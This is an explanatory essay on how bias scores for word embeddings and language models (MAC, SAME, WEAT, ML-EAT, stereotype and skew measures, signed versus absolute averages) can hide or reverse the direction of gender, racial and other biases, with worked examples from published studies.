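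Adding makes some sense in the setting that Manzini and colleagues had in mind. Their targets are words such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and their attributes are words such as "violent" that should not be associated with any of them, so any closeness is unwelcome. But if "violent" moved away from "mosque" and closer to "church" by the same amount, MAC would be unchanged, even though the association would now be with a different religion. MAC would also show more bias if "violent" moved equally closer to all three, although no religion would stand out.

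Manzini and colleagues use MAC to judge debiasing. Their two methods raised it for gender from 0.623 to 0.700 and 0.747, for race from 0.892 to 0.925 and 0.985, and for religion from 0.859 to 0.934 and 0.894. They conclude from these increases that bias fell. The targets and attributes did move apart on average, but that can happen while the imbalance between groups grows. If a word's cosines with two groups fell from 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.35 and 0.15, MAC would rise from 0.65 to 0.75 and the gap between the groups would double.

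Schröder and colleagues advise against using MAC, but researchers have kept using it. *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) uses it as the main measure of whether debiasing worked, and justifies the choice by saying that MAC extends WEAT to more than two groups. But as *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* points out, WEAT defines bias by relative distances, while MAC does not compare groups.

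### Comparable sizes and a trustworthy zero

What should a bias score be able to do? Schröder and colleagues propose two formal requirements:

- A score is *magnitude-comparable* if its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on where an embedding places the groups' words. Otherwise a score of 0.2 could be extreme in one model and mild in another.
- A score is *unbiased-trustworthy* if it takes its no-bias value when every target word is equally close to all the groups, and only then. One biased word is enough to make a list biased, even if the leans of its words cancel out on average.

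For a single word, the raw cosine difference a₁ − a₂ meets the second requirement, since it is zero exactly when the two strengths are equal, but it fails the first. If v₁ and v₂ are the averages of the groups' word vectors, each scaled to length 1, the largest possible difference is the distance between them, ‖v₁ − v₂‖. A model that places men's and women's words close together therefore cannot produce a large difference for any word.

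The 2024 paper reports this distance for ten language models, from 0.198 in a small version of RoBERTa to 5.206 in XLNet. The XLNet figure cannot be right under the paper's formula, because two averages of length-1 vectors are at most 2 apart. The calculation presumably used vectors of other lengths. The argument doesn't depend on these figures, but they are a poor guide to how much the range varies between models.

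Softmax doesn't solve this. It calculates d from the same difference, so the largest possible d also depends on the distance between the groups.

The 2021 draft proposes a score that does solve it, called SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings). It divides the raw difference by the distance between the group averages:

(a₁ − a₂) / ‖v₁ − v₂‖ = cos(w, v₁ − v₂)

SAME's signed score for a single word runs from −1 to +1 in every embedding and is zero only if the word is neutral. It is close to Direct Bias without the absolute value, but it finds the gender direction by averaging instead of PCA. For a list of words, SAME averages the absolute values, so the result is zero only if every word is neutral. An average of signed scores can also be zero because positive and negative values cancel.

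So a single word's score can keep its sign and still meet both requirements. Dropping the sign helps only when scores are averaged, and the individual signed scores can still be published next to the average. (Schröder and colleagues also propose a signed average and a measure of spread to accompany SAME.)

With more than two groups, the SAME score has no sign even for a single word. SAME takes one group as a baseline, measures how far the word leans along the line between the baseline and each other group, removes any part it has already counted, and adds up the sizes. The total doesn't show which group the word leans towards. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which gives the size of a word's bias among several groups but not the extremes for each group.

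Schröder and colleagues claim that this total can never exceed 1, but their proof treats the lengths of perpendicular parts as if they added up to the length of the whole. If the lines to two other groups are at right angles and a word lies halfway between them, its size along each line is 0.71 and the total is 1.41. The maximum is lower when the lines are closer to parallel, so the range depends on the groups, and SAME is magnitude-comparable only for two groups.

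They also count MAC as magnitude-comparable, which is a mistake for a similar reason: its highest and lowest values depend on how tightly the groups' words cluster. With these corrections, the scores compare as follows:

| Score | Shows direction | Same range in every embedding | No-bias value only if every word is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine difference, one word | Yes | No | Yes |
| SAME, one word, two groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
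| SAME, list of words, two groups | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAME, more than two groups | No | No | Yes |
| Direct Bias | No | Yes | No |
| MAC | No | No | No |

Comparing models requires a shared range of scores, but a shared range is not enough. Only a vector that points exactly along the line between the groups reaches the maximum of 1, and real words may score far below that.

### How well the scores recover a known bias

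In the 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues also tested the scores on models whose bias was known. They trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences about 258 occupations, controlling how often each occupation appeared with male and female pronouns. They then measured how closely each score followed those proportions, using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another explains. Because Direct Bias and MAC have no direction, the researchers compared them with how far each proportion was from an even split. The average R² was about 0.4 for the raw difference and SAME, which differ only by a constant factor within one model. It was about 0.1 for Direct Bias and about 0 for MAC.

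Schröder and colleagues attribute the poor result of Direct Bias to PCA. In models where Direct Bias did much worse than SAME, the PCA direction differed from the averaged direction by 17.6 degrees on average, compared with 10.9 degrees in models where the two scores did about equally well.

Dropping the sign may also explain part of the gap, because removing it from a noisy score can make even the sizes look less accurate. If two quantities are normally distributed around zero and have an R² of 0.4, the R² between their sizes is only about 0.13, because much of the original agreement was about direction. Many of the 330 models were designed to lean heavily towards one gender, which would weaken this effect, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap it explains.

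### When size is enough

Sometimes the question is only how far an embedding is from neutral. Someone screening thousands of words for problems may just want to find the most lopsided ones and examine them by hand. Calculating |d| also requires only the embedding, not stereotype labels, which take time to collect, vary between countries, and may not exist for less studied groups. If a strict average such as SAME is zero, every word on the list is neutral, although measured scores are rarely exactly zero unless a debiasing method has forced them to be.

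*Gender Bias in Multimodal Models* (Mandal, Little and Leavy, 2023), an audit of the image-and-text model CLIP, shows both the advantage and the drawback of reporting only the size of a bias. The researchers collected photographs of men and women through image searches in nine world regions. They measured how close the photographs were to five adjectives associated with men and five associated with women. For each region, they added up the average cosines for men and for women, and reported the absolute difference between the two totals.

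The difference was highest, at 0.10, in West Asia and North Africa and in South Asia. Across the regions, it had a correlation of −0.84 with the Global Gender Gap Index, on which a higher score means more equality. It is reasonable to compare size with such an index because lower equality need not shift the totals in any particular direction.

The two regions with the highest difference lean in opposite directions. In West Asia and North Africa the total was 1.92 for women and 1.82 for men, while in South Asia it was 1.77 for women and 1.87 for men. For occupations, the score was 0.07 both in West Asia and North Africa and in sub-Saharan Africa, but women had the higher total in the first region and men in the second.

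These totals combine masculine and feminine adjectives, so even with the sign restored they would show only whether men's or women's photographs were closer to the adjectives as a whole. In West Asia and North Africa, masculine adjectives scored higher than feminine ones by 0.10 for men and 0.04 for women, which fits the stereotype. In South Asia the gap was 0.07 for both, so the adjectives showed no stereotypical pattern, even though the region had one of the two highest scores for gender difference.

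## From group sign to stereotype sign

The sign of d shows only which group a word leans towards. A d of +0.15 fits the stereotype about nurses and goes against the one about carpenters. To separate the two cases, an analyst gives each word a stereotype label, y, which is +1 if the stereotype names the first group (women here) and −1 if it names the second. The stereotype-oriented score is

s = y × d

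| Word | y | d | s | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | +1 | +0.15 | +0.15 | Stereotypical |
| nurse | +1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | Anti-stereotypical |
| carpenter | −1 | −0.15 | +0.15 | Stereotypical |
| carpenter | −1 | +0.15 | −0.15 | Anti-stereotypical |

Unlike d, s doesn't depend on which group comes first. Putting men first reverses the signs of both y and d, so their product, s, stays the same. This helps when comparing papers that use opposite conventions.

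If an analyst labelled each word by the group it leans towards in the embedding, y would always have the same sign as d. Then s would equal |d|, and no word could count as anti-stereotypical.

### Where the labels come from

Labour statistics are a common source of stereotype labels. WinoBias, a set of test sentences about occupations, has 20 occupations in which most US workers are women and 20 in which most are men. Such labels are easy to obtain and reproduce, but they record who does a job rather than who people believe does it. Statistics and beliefs mostly agree for occupations dominated by one gender, such as nursing, but are less likely to agree when an occupation is close to evenly split.

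*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) matches the WinoBias occupations to US figures for 2023. Women were 48.1% of salespeople, 46.1% of analysts and 45.5% of physicians. Under a simple majority rule, all three count as men's jobs. A few more years of hiring could reverse those labels, and therefore the sign of s, even if the embedding and people's beliefs stayed the same.

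The matching can also go wrong. The figure for "housekeeper" is 42.1%, because it comes from a broad category that covers cleaning and maintenance of both buildings and grounds. The majority rule would therefore label "housekeeper" as a man's job, and an embedding that links housekeepers with women would count as anti-stereotypical. The figure for "attendant" combines flight attendants with parking attendants, among others. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had a similar difficulty because their embedding had vectors only for single words. They shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations that they could not shorten this way.

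Labels can differ between countries too. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, collected official figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, and counted an occupation as balanced if each gender had between 45% and 55% of the jobs. By this rule, doctors are balanced in France and Norway, whereas WinoBias treats "physician" as a man's job. If "doctor" has a d of +0.10, it is anti-stereotypical by the WinoBias label, but there is no stereotype to oppose under the Norwegian figures. For such words it may be best to set y to 0 and leave them out of any average.

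Surveys and annotator ratings measure beliefs directly. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected ratings from US crowd workers, and Schröder and colleagues reused them in 2021 to sort occupations into stereotypically male and female lists. People can also rate words that don't name occupations, such as "gentle" or "logical". But a handful of raters from one country may not represent anyone else, and they may disagree with each other. An analyst can keep only the words on which nearly all raters agree, but the score then covers only the clearest stereotypes.

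Suppose an embedding follows the stereotype for all 40 occupations on a list, but four of the labels are reversed. The analyst will report four anti-stereotypical associations that do not exist. If the four words have typical scores, the average s will also fall by a fifth, for example from 0.20 to 0.16. In practice the average will probably fall less, because the doubtful labels tend to belong to evenly split occupations, whose scores are often near zero. The four anti-stereotypical findings will still be false, even if the scores are small.

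### Parity or the workforce

These scores take an even split between the groups as zero, and a different reference distribution can change their sign. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.70 for women. The difference is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 from parity, but 0.70 − 0.87 = −0.17 from a workforce that is 87% women. (This is close to the true figure for US registered nurses, which Data USA's *Registered nurses* page gives as 87.8% for 2024.) On the scale of d, which is twice as wide, the values are +0.40 and −0.34.

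The two references give opposite signs whenever the probability lies between 0.50 and 0.87. The negative value means that "nurse" leans towards women less than the actual workforce does. "Understated" would be a better name for this than "anti-stereotypical", which wrongly suggests that the word leans towards men.

Touileb and colleagues call parity the normative reference and the workforce the descriptive one. The case for parity is strongest where embeddings affect decisions about people. A recruitment system that matched the nursing workforce exactly would still disadvantage male applicants because of who held the job before them. A parity reference also doesn't need to be updated or matched to job categories.

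The case for using the workforce as the reference is that society is already unequal, so an accurate description of it will be too. Touileb and colleagues argue that census data provide a reliable ground truth, which matters if the purpose is to learn about society from its texts. Embeddings reflect employment to some extent. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 in US data, and *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a weaker correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom.

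But a workforce reference treats existing inequality as unbiased. If the probability for "nurse" rose from 0.70 to 0.87, the embedding would become more stereotypical, yet its measured bias would fall to zero. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that prejudice can be identified only by its harmful consequences, and that dealing with it requires knowledge of a particular society. If they are right, no formula can determine which reference to use, and an analyst has to choose one based on what the embedding is for.

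Touileb and colleagues recommend using both references. They tested ten language models by hiding words such as "she" or "the uncle" in sentences about occupations and recording the probabilities the models gave to each gender. The probabilities are outputs rather than embeddings, but the question about references is the same. The scores are percentages of agreement with the reference, so higher is better. For US occupations, the large version of RoBERTa scored 0.31% against parity and 42.81% against the census.

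RoBERTa's 42.81% agreement with the census is weak evidence that it had learned much about the labour market, because all of it came from occupations dominated by women. The model matched none of the occupations that were balanced or dominated by men. The smaller RoBERTa had exactly the same breakdown. The most likely explanation is that both models leaned towards women for nearly every occupation and so agreed with the census wherever women were the majority.

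Comparing embeddings with a workforce reference is also a problem because a softmax probability depends on the temperature. For a cosine gap of 0.08 in favour of women, the probability for women is 0.52 at a temperature of 1, 0.69 at 0.1, and almost 1 at 0.01. All three differences from parity are positive, but the differences from the 87% workforce reference are −0.35, −0.18 and +0.13. The sign changes at a temperature of about 0.042, so an analyst could get either sign from the same embedding.

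A workforce reference is therefore safer with numbers that are already shares, such as counts of passages. Another option is to fit a line that predicts each word's score from its workforce share, much as Garg and colleagues converted scores into percentages, and see which words lie above or below it. But the differences from a line fitted in the usual way average to zero, so this method can't show whether the whole list leans towards one gender.

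### How WEAT gets its sign

WEAT has no explicit labels, but its word lists do the same job. Call the two target lists X and Y (they have equal length) and the two attribute lists A and B. For each target word w, let g(w) be the raw cosine difference, with A as the first group and B as the second. The effect size is

(mean of g over X − mean of g over Y) / (standard deviation of g over X and Y together)

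The tester pairs X with A and Y with B in advance. For example, X might be "nurse, teacher, librarian", paired with women's words as A, and Y might be "programmer, engineer, scientist", paired with men's words as B. This is equivalent to giving each word in X the label y = +1 and each word in Y the label y = −1. The numerator is then exactly twice the average of y × g(w), so WEAT's score is already positive when the associations follow the stereotype on average and negative when they oppose it. Swapping X and Y reverses the sign.

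Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their stereotype tests, including the word lists, from earlier psychological studies. In the online version of the career and family test, for instance, the 38,797 participants with usable data associated women more with family. A positive effect size therefore meant that the embedding showed the same stereotype as the human participants.

The sign's meaning is less clear when researchers choose how to pair the lists. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, added a test that pairs male names with pleasant words and female names with unpleasant ones. A static embedding scored −1.31, so the female names were closer to the pleasant words. That result is anti-stereotypical only if men are stereotyped as more pleasant, which is doubtful.

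WEAT can also be zero when every word is biased. Suppose X and Y each contain two words, with cosine differences of 0.06 and 0.14 in favour of women. Both sets average 0.10, so the effect size is 0. Adding the same amount to every word's g changes neither the difference between the averages nor the standard deviation, so a lean that all the words share doesn't affect the result. If all the words have the same g, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined, even if every word is neutral.

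As Schröder and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper, WEAT is a test of one hypothesis and overlooks biases that depart from it. (It is also sensitive to the choice of words.)

### The one-sided test and the absolute effect size

To compute WEAT's p-value, the tester divides the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and finds the fraction of divisions that give a larger difference than the original lists. A small fraction is evidence for the stereotype. If the original difference is strongly negative, meaning the association is strongly anti-stereotypical, nearly every other division gives a larger one, so the p-value is close to 1 and the result counts as non-significant.

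Tan and Celis ran up to 92 tests on each of seven models and counted the significant positive effects. The share was 58% for the static embedding, 48% for the smaller version of BERT and 23% for the larger version of GPT-2. Some effects were large and negative. One test was based on evidence that people find women who succeed in stereotypically male jobs less likable than similar men. In GPT, one version of this test gave −1.57, an effect in the opposite direction. Tan and Celis may have been right to count only the expected direction, since they were looking for harm to particular groups. But a model with a low count could be close to neutral or have many associations that oppose the stereotypes.

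Other researchers drop the sign of the effect size but keep the one-sided test, so the effect size and p-value can lead to different conclusions. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, take a larger absolute effect size to mean more bias, and treat a p-value of at least 0.05 as a sign of no bias in the positive direction. Their test of BERT with science, arts and gender gave an effect size of −0.91 and a p-value of 0.88, which is a considerable bias by absolute size but no evidence of bias in the expected direction. A test in the other direction would have had a p-value of roughly 0.12, so the evidence for a reversed stereotype was also weak. A two-sided test would have covered both directions.

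Dropping the sign can also distort a trend. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021) applies WEAT to a century of US case law in five-year periods. Words about occupations leaned towards men in every period before 1980, then stayed near zero, leaning slightly towards women. The paper describes this change of direction in its text, but its graph shows absolute values "for clarity". There, a score that crosses zero looks like a bias that shrank and then grew again.

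### The nine patterns of ML-EAT

A positive WEAT result shows only that X leans towards A more than Y does. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, use two of the original tests to show that different patterns of association can produce such a result. Musical instruments and weapons gave an effect size of 1.53 for pleasantness, and the names of young and old people gave 1.21. Instruments were closer to pleasant words and weapons to unpleasant ones, but the names of both young and old people were closer to pleasant words, the young people's names slightly more so.

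ML-EAT, the Multilevel Embedding Association Test, reports three levels of detail:

1. The usual WEAT effect size.
2. A separate effect size for each target list, showing whether it leans towards A or B, with its own p-value.
3. The average cosine for each of the four combinations of target and attribute lists, with its spread.

At the second level, each target list can lean towards A, towards B, or towards neither. A lean counts if it is statistically significant and has an effect size of at least 0.2. Three possibilities for each of two lists give nine patterns, which fall into four types:

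| Type | Number of patterns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent | 2 | The lists lean towards different attributes |
| Uniform | 2 | Both lists lean towards the same attribute |
| Singular | 4 | Only one list leans |
| Non-directional | 1 | Neither list leans |

One of the two divergent patterns is the full stereotype, with X leaning towards A and Y towards B. The other is its complete reversal, which is the clearest form of an anti-stereotypical result.

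Wolfe and colleagues repeated the ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues, whose effect sizes were all large and positive. Only the tests about insects and weapons were divergent, and none of the social bias tests showed the full stereotype. In the test of gender, career and family, which had the largest effect size (1.81), female names leaned strongly towards family words, but male names had no significant lean. The test of mathematics, arts and gender had an effect size of 1.05, although neither list leaned significantly. Its cosines differed by only about 0.01, but the effect size was large because this difference was divided by a standard deviation that was also small.

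Wolfe and colleagues tested how CLIP associates photographs of White and Black people with pleasant and unpleasant words. With the words on their own, the WEAT effect size was +1.05, which favours White people. With each word in the phrase "a picture that brings to mind", it was −1.20, which favours Black people. Both results were significant. At the second level, however, both groups leaned towards the unpleasant words in both tests. The effect sizes were −1.27 for White people and −1.40 for Black people with the words alone, and −0.94 and −0.87 with the phrase. The WEAT sign reversed because Black people leaned slightly further towards the unpleasant words in the first test and White people did in the second.

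ML-EAT also shows when similar associations cancel out in the overall score. In the smallest GPT-2 model, male and female names both lean towards career words, with effect sizes of 1.31 and 1.30, so the test of gender, career and family gives an overall effect size of 0.08, which looks like no bias. At the third level, all the average cosines in this test are 0.97 or 0.98, and Wolfe and colleagues warn that effect sizes may be unreliable when a model's vectors all point in nearly the same direction.

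The "neither" label includes cases where the test was too weak to detect a lean, since some attribute lists have only eight words. A singular pattern may therefore be a divergent one with too little data, so it is safer to read the patterns together with the effect sizes.

### Skew and stereotype

A word list has a skew when all its words lean towards the same group, regardless of the stereotypes about them. *Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distinction between skew and stereotype for language models that fill in a missing pronoun. A typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", with "he" hidden. The researchers recorded whether the model ranked "he" or "she" higher, and compared the results with the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers.

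Stereotype and skew are both differences between F1 scores, which measure accuracy in a way that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and are calculated separately for male and female pronouns. Stereotype is the F1 score on the stereotypical answers minus the F1 score on the anti-stereotypical ones. Skew is the F1 score for male pronouns minus the score for female ones. A model that always answered "he" would have a stereotype score of 0 because it would treat physicians and secretaries alike. If half the correct answers were male, its F1 scores would be 0.67 for male pronouns and 0 for female ones, giving a skew of 0.67.

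Both differences have signs, but de Vassimon Manela and colleagues take absolute values before averaging because they want "the extent of gender bias rather than its direction". A model that always answered "she" would therefore have the same average skew as one that always answered "he", and a model that reversed every stereotype would have the same average stereotype as one that followed them all.

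They also found that models with more skew tended to have less stereotype, and suggested a trade-off between the two. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a model that answers "he" nearly every time can't distinguish much between occupations.

Schröder and colleagues adapted the distinction to embeddings in their 2021 draft. Skew is the average of the words' signed SAME scores, so its sign shows the direction of the overall bias. Stereotype is the standard deviation of those scores, which measures how much they vary between words. A standard deviation is never negative and requires no labels, so it can't show whether the differences follow the stereotypes or oppose them. An embedding that linked nurses with men and carpenters with women could have the same Stereotype value as one that did the opposite.

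Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, do use labels. Their evaluations, called RUTEd (for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects"), ask language models for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for learners of English. Each text features a person in one of the 40 WinoBias occupations. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation, depending on the model, classified each as being about a man or a woman by its pronouns, and calculated three averages:

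- *Stereotype* is the share of texts with the stereotypical gender minus the share with the other gender.
- *Skew* is the share about men minus the share about women.
- *Neutrality* is the absolute value of that second difference, taken for each occupation before averaging.

The first is the average of s, the second is the average of d with men as the first group, and the third is the average of |d|. Only neutrality loses the sign. All three measure generated text, but the formulas work equally well with group probabilities from embeddings.

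The next table applies them to four invented embeddings, with women as the first group. Each embedding has two occupations stereotyped as female and two stereotyped as male.

| Embedding | d, "nurse" and "receptionist" | d, "carpenter" and "mechanic" | Average of \|d\| | Skew (average of d) | Standard deviation of d | Average of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
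| Reversed | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Male skew only | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype and skew | 0 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

The average of |d| is the same for all four embeddings. Skew and the standard deviation together separate them into three kinds, but can't distinguish the first from the second, because that requires the labels. The average of s distinguishes those two, but is the same for the first and the last, although no occupation in the last leans towards women. Skew and the average of s together separate all four.

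This works because the list has equal numbers of female and male stereotypes, as WinoBias does. With 30 occupations labelled female and 10 labelled male, an embedding that leaned towards women by 0.20 for every occupation would have an average s of +0.10. It would look mildly stereotypical despite treating all the occupations alike. Averaging each set separately and weighting the two averages equally, as WEAT does, avoids this problem.

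Skew also complicates the label "anti-stereotypical" for a single word. Garg and colleagues found that occupations in their historical embeddings were, on average, closer to men than to women. Suppose the average d is −0.10 and "nurse" has a d of −0.02. Its s is negative, so the association is anti-stereotypical by the definition used so far. But "nurse" is 0.08 closer to women than the average occupation is, so it follows the stereotype relative to that average. The list average is thus a third reference, alongside parity and the workforce.

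Which score matters depends on the use. If a system compares men's and women's CVs with a single advertisement for a nurse, the −0.02 is probably the relevant score, because the other occupations play no part in the ranking. If it ranks different jobs for one woman's CV, a lean that all the jobs share doesn't affect their order, but the +0.08 could move nursing up the list.

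## Combining scores over many words and more than two groups

Researchers usually publish one figure for a whole list of words. If they get it by averaging signed scores, positive and negative values can cancel, so an embedding full of strong associations can end up with the same figure as a neutral one. Here are three invented embeddings, each measured on four occupations:

| Embedding | s for "nurse", "receptionist", "carpenter", "mechanic" | Average of s | Average of \|s\| |
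|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | +0.20, +0.20, +0.20, +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Anti-stereotypical | −0.20, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mixed | +0.20, −0.20, +0.20, −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Only the average of s distinguishes the first two embeddings, but it gives the mixed embedding a 0, the same score that four neutral words would get.

### Separating the positive and negative parts

The repair is to average the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores separately. S+ is the average of s after setting every negative score to zero. S− is the average size of the negative scores after setting every positive score to zero:

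S+ = (1/n) Σ max(s, 0)

S− = (1/n) Σ max(−s, 0)

Any single score equals its positive part minus its negative part, and its size equals the sum of the two parts. The same is true of the averages:

average of s = S+ − S−

average of |s| = S+ + S−

For the mixed embedding, S+ and S− are both 0.10, while for four neutral words they are both 0.

Both formulas divide by n, the number of words on the whole list. Suppose 36 occupations score +0.20 and four score −0.20. Then S+ is 0.18 and S− is 0.02, and subtracting S− from S+ gives the correct average of +0.16. An analyst who divided each total by the number of words with that sign would get 0.20 for both parts, as if positive and negative associations were balanced in the embedding.

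A reader can also recover S+ and S− from any paper that gives the averages of s and |s|. S+ is half the sum of the two averages, and S− is half the amount by which the average of |s| exceeds the average of s.

S+ and S− don't show how many words have negative scores or why positive and negative scores cancel. An S− of 0.10 could mean that half the words score −0.20 or that one word in eight scores −0.80, so publishing the number of negative scores helps. An embedding with a male skew of 0.20 for all four occupations also has the same S+ and S− as the mixed embedding. Averaging the scores for female-labelled and male-labelled occupations separately distinguishes the two. The averages are −0.20 and +0.20 for the embedding with the male skew, but both are 0 for the mixed embedding.

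Noise also raises the average of |s|, even when there is no bias. For example, *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) calculates that a language model answering each question ten times at random would average about 0.25 on a similar scale from 0 to 1.

### Total and absolute bias

Much of the evidence that opposite biases cancel in practice comes from model outputs rather than embeddings, but the arithmetic is the same. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, trained 63 classifiers to rate film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They made a male and a female version of each test review by swapping words such as "he" and "she", then subtracted the female version's rating from the male version's. The total bias is the average of these differences, and the absolute bias is the average of their absolute values. They report both because opposite biases in individual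 reviews cancel in the total.

Two of the classifiers show how much this can matter. Both started from versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and Jentzsch and Turan trained them on unaltered reviews and tested them with the same 17 pairs of gendered words:

| Classifier | Total bias | Absolute bias | Part favouring male versions | Part favouring female versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | +0.0002 | 0.0093 | 0.00475 | 0.00455 |
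| ALBERT large | +0.0130 | 0.0155 | 0.01425 | 0.00125 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The larger model has 65 times the total bias of the smaller one but only 1.7 times the absolute bias. This is because swapping the words moved the smaller model's ratings almost as much in favour of women as in favour of men, while nearly all the movement in the larger model favoured men. All these values are small on a scale from −1 to +1, so a swap rarely changes a rating by much.

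Across the 63 classifiers, total and absolute bias had a correlation of only 0.37. Less accurate classifiers tended to have higher absolute bias (correlation −0.48), but accuracy was almost uncorrelated with total bias (0.04). One possible explanation is that a poor classifier's output varies more erratically with any change of wording, which would raise absolute bias without favouring either gender.

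### Opposite biases in reward models

Scores for different kinds of stereotype can also cancel out. A reward model scores possible answers to a prompt, and developers use its scores to train a language model. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models on 2,123 sentence pairs from StereoSet, recording whether the stereotypical or the anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher.

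Their summary score is a log-odds: the logarithm of the number of pairs in which the model preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation, divided by the number in which it preferred the stereotypical one. A negative value therefore means a preference for stereotypes, the opposite of the convention for s. These are the results for a model called Skywork-8B, with the log-odds also converted into percentages:

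| Category | Pairs | Log-odds | Stereotypical continuation preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 63.6% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 57.8% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 42.8% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 39.7% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 50.9% |

The overall figure is close to an even split, although none of the four categories is. Gender and profession lean towards stereotypes by about as many pairs as race and religion lean away from them. The religion result is the least certain because 78 pairs are too few to establish its direction.

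Three other models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely also had overall scores near zero, from −0.101 to −0.213. All three preferred the stereotypical continuation for gender and profession. In a wider group of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse, while for race the models split seven to seven. An average over models would therefore show the gender bias but could miss the racial one.

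The StereoSet figures also show that an average size depends on when the analyst drops the signs. Count each pair as +1 if the model prefers the stereotypical continuation and −1 if it prefers the other. Dropping the signs before any averaging always gives an average size of 1. Averaging within each category, dropping the signs, and then averaging the categories weighted by their number of pairs gives 0.165. Dropping the sign only after averaging everything gives 0.018. The second figure is the most informative here, but it still doesn't show how much the pairs within a category cancel out. The same choice arises for embeddings when an analyst averages a word's score over many sentences before comparing words. Analysts who publish an average size should therefore specify the level of averaging at which they dropped the signs.

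Ghazaryan and Dönmez also measured gender bias by occupation, using sentences that differed only in a pronoun. For each occupation, they subtracted the reward for the male version from the reward for the female one. Reward models use different scales, so the raw averages are not comparable between models, but dividing the signed average by the average size removes the scale:

(S+ − S−) / (S+ + S−)

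Here S+ covers the occupations that lean towards women and S− those that lean towards men. The ratio is +1 or −1 when every occupation leans the same way and 0 when the leans cancel completely. For Skywork-8B, the signed average was −0.873 and the average size 1.253, so the ratio is −0.70, which indicates a fairly consistent lean towards men. For Eurus-RM-7B, the averages were −1.175 and 26.975, so the ratio is only −0.04. Its signed average is further from zero than Skywork-8B's, but almost all of its bias cancels. Each occupation had only two pairs of sentences, so part of the average size is probably noise.

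### A score of 50 in WinoQueer-NL

*WinoQueer-NL* (Beuk and Spanakis, 2026) tests language models for bias against LGBTQ+ people with 42,906 pairs of Dutch sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ identity, and the other applies it to straight or cisgender people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotypical sentence, so 50 means no overall preference. Beuk and Spanakis warn that a score near 50 can come from strong preferences in opposite directions.

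The average score over 13 models was 50.53. Scores for single identities ranged from 5.85, for gay people in Llama-3.2-1B, to 98.33, for non-binary people in a small Dutch version of GPT-2. Llama-3.2-1B also scored 96.42 for non-binary people, yet its nine identity scores averaged 48.24. Those nine scores were on average 16.7 points from 50, about nine times as far from 50 as the 48.24 average.

The sign of a signed average can also depend on how the identities are weighted. "LGBTQ" and "queer" together account for 48% of the sentence pairs, while "non-binary" accounts for 4%. Beuk and Spanakis therefore publish one average that counts every pair equally and another that counts every identity equally. Neither is wrong, but they measure different things, and for three of the 13 models they fall on opposite sides of 50. DistilmBERT, for example, scores 47.32 by pairs and 54.52 by identities.

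A score below 50 is also hard to interpret. Beuk and Spanakis note that it may reflect how rarely words such as "cis" appear in ordinary text, rather than a favourable view of the LGBTQ+ identity. The scores for gay people therefore do not prove that the models reverse the stereotypes, but they do show that a single average hides large differences between identities.

### When changes cancel

S+ and S− can both stay the same even when the scores of individual words change. Suppose that compressing an embedding moves "nurse" from +0.20 to −0.20 and "mechanic" from −0.20 to +0.20. The two words have exchanged scores, so neither S+ nor S− changes. To detect the change, an analyst has to compare each word's score before and after compression, for example by averaging the absolute change in s.

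In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found this pattern in language models' outputs. They compared the answers of ten models, question by question, with those of 50 quantized versions, which are smaller because they store their numbers less precisely. In one of the 13 test sets, 21% of the answers changed between biased and unbiased even where the overall score showed no significant change. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

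Answers a model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Something similar probably applies to embeddings, where a small disturbance can more easily reverse the sign of a score near zero.

### Three or more groups

With three or more groups, no single sign can show which one a word leans towards, because a word can lean towards one group relative to a second and away from it relative to a third. One solution is a signed residual for each group, which is the group's probability minus its share in the reference distribution:

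r_g = p_g − ref_g

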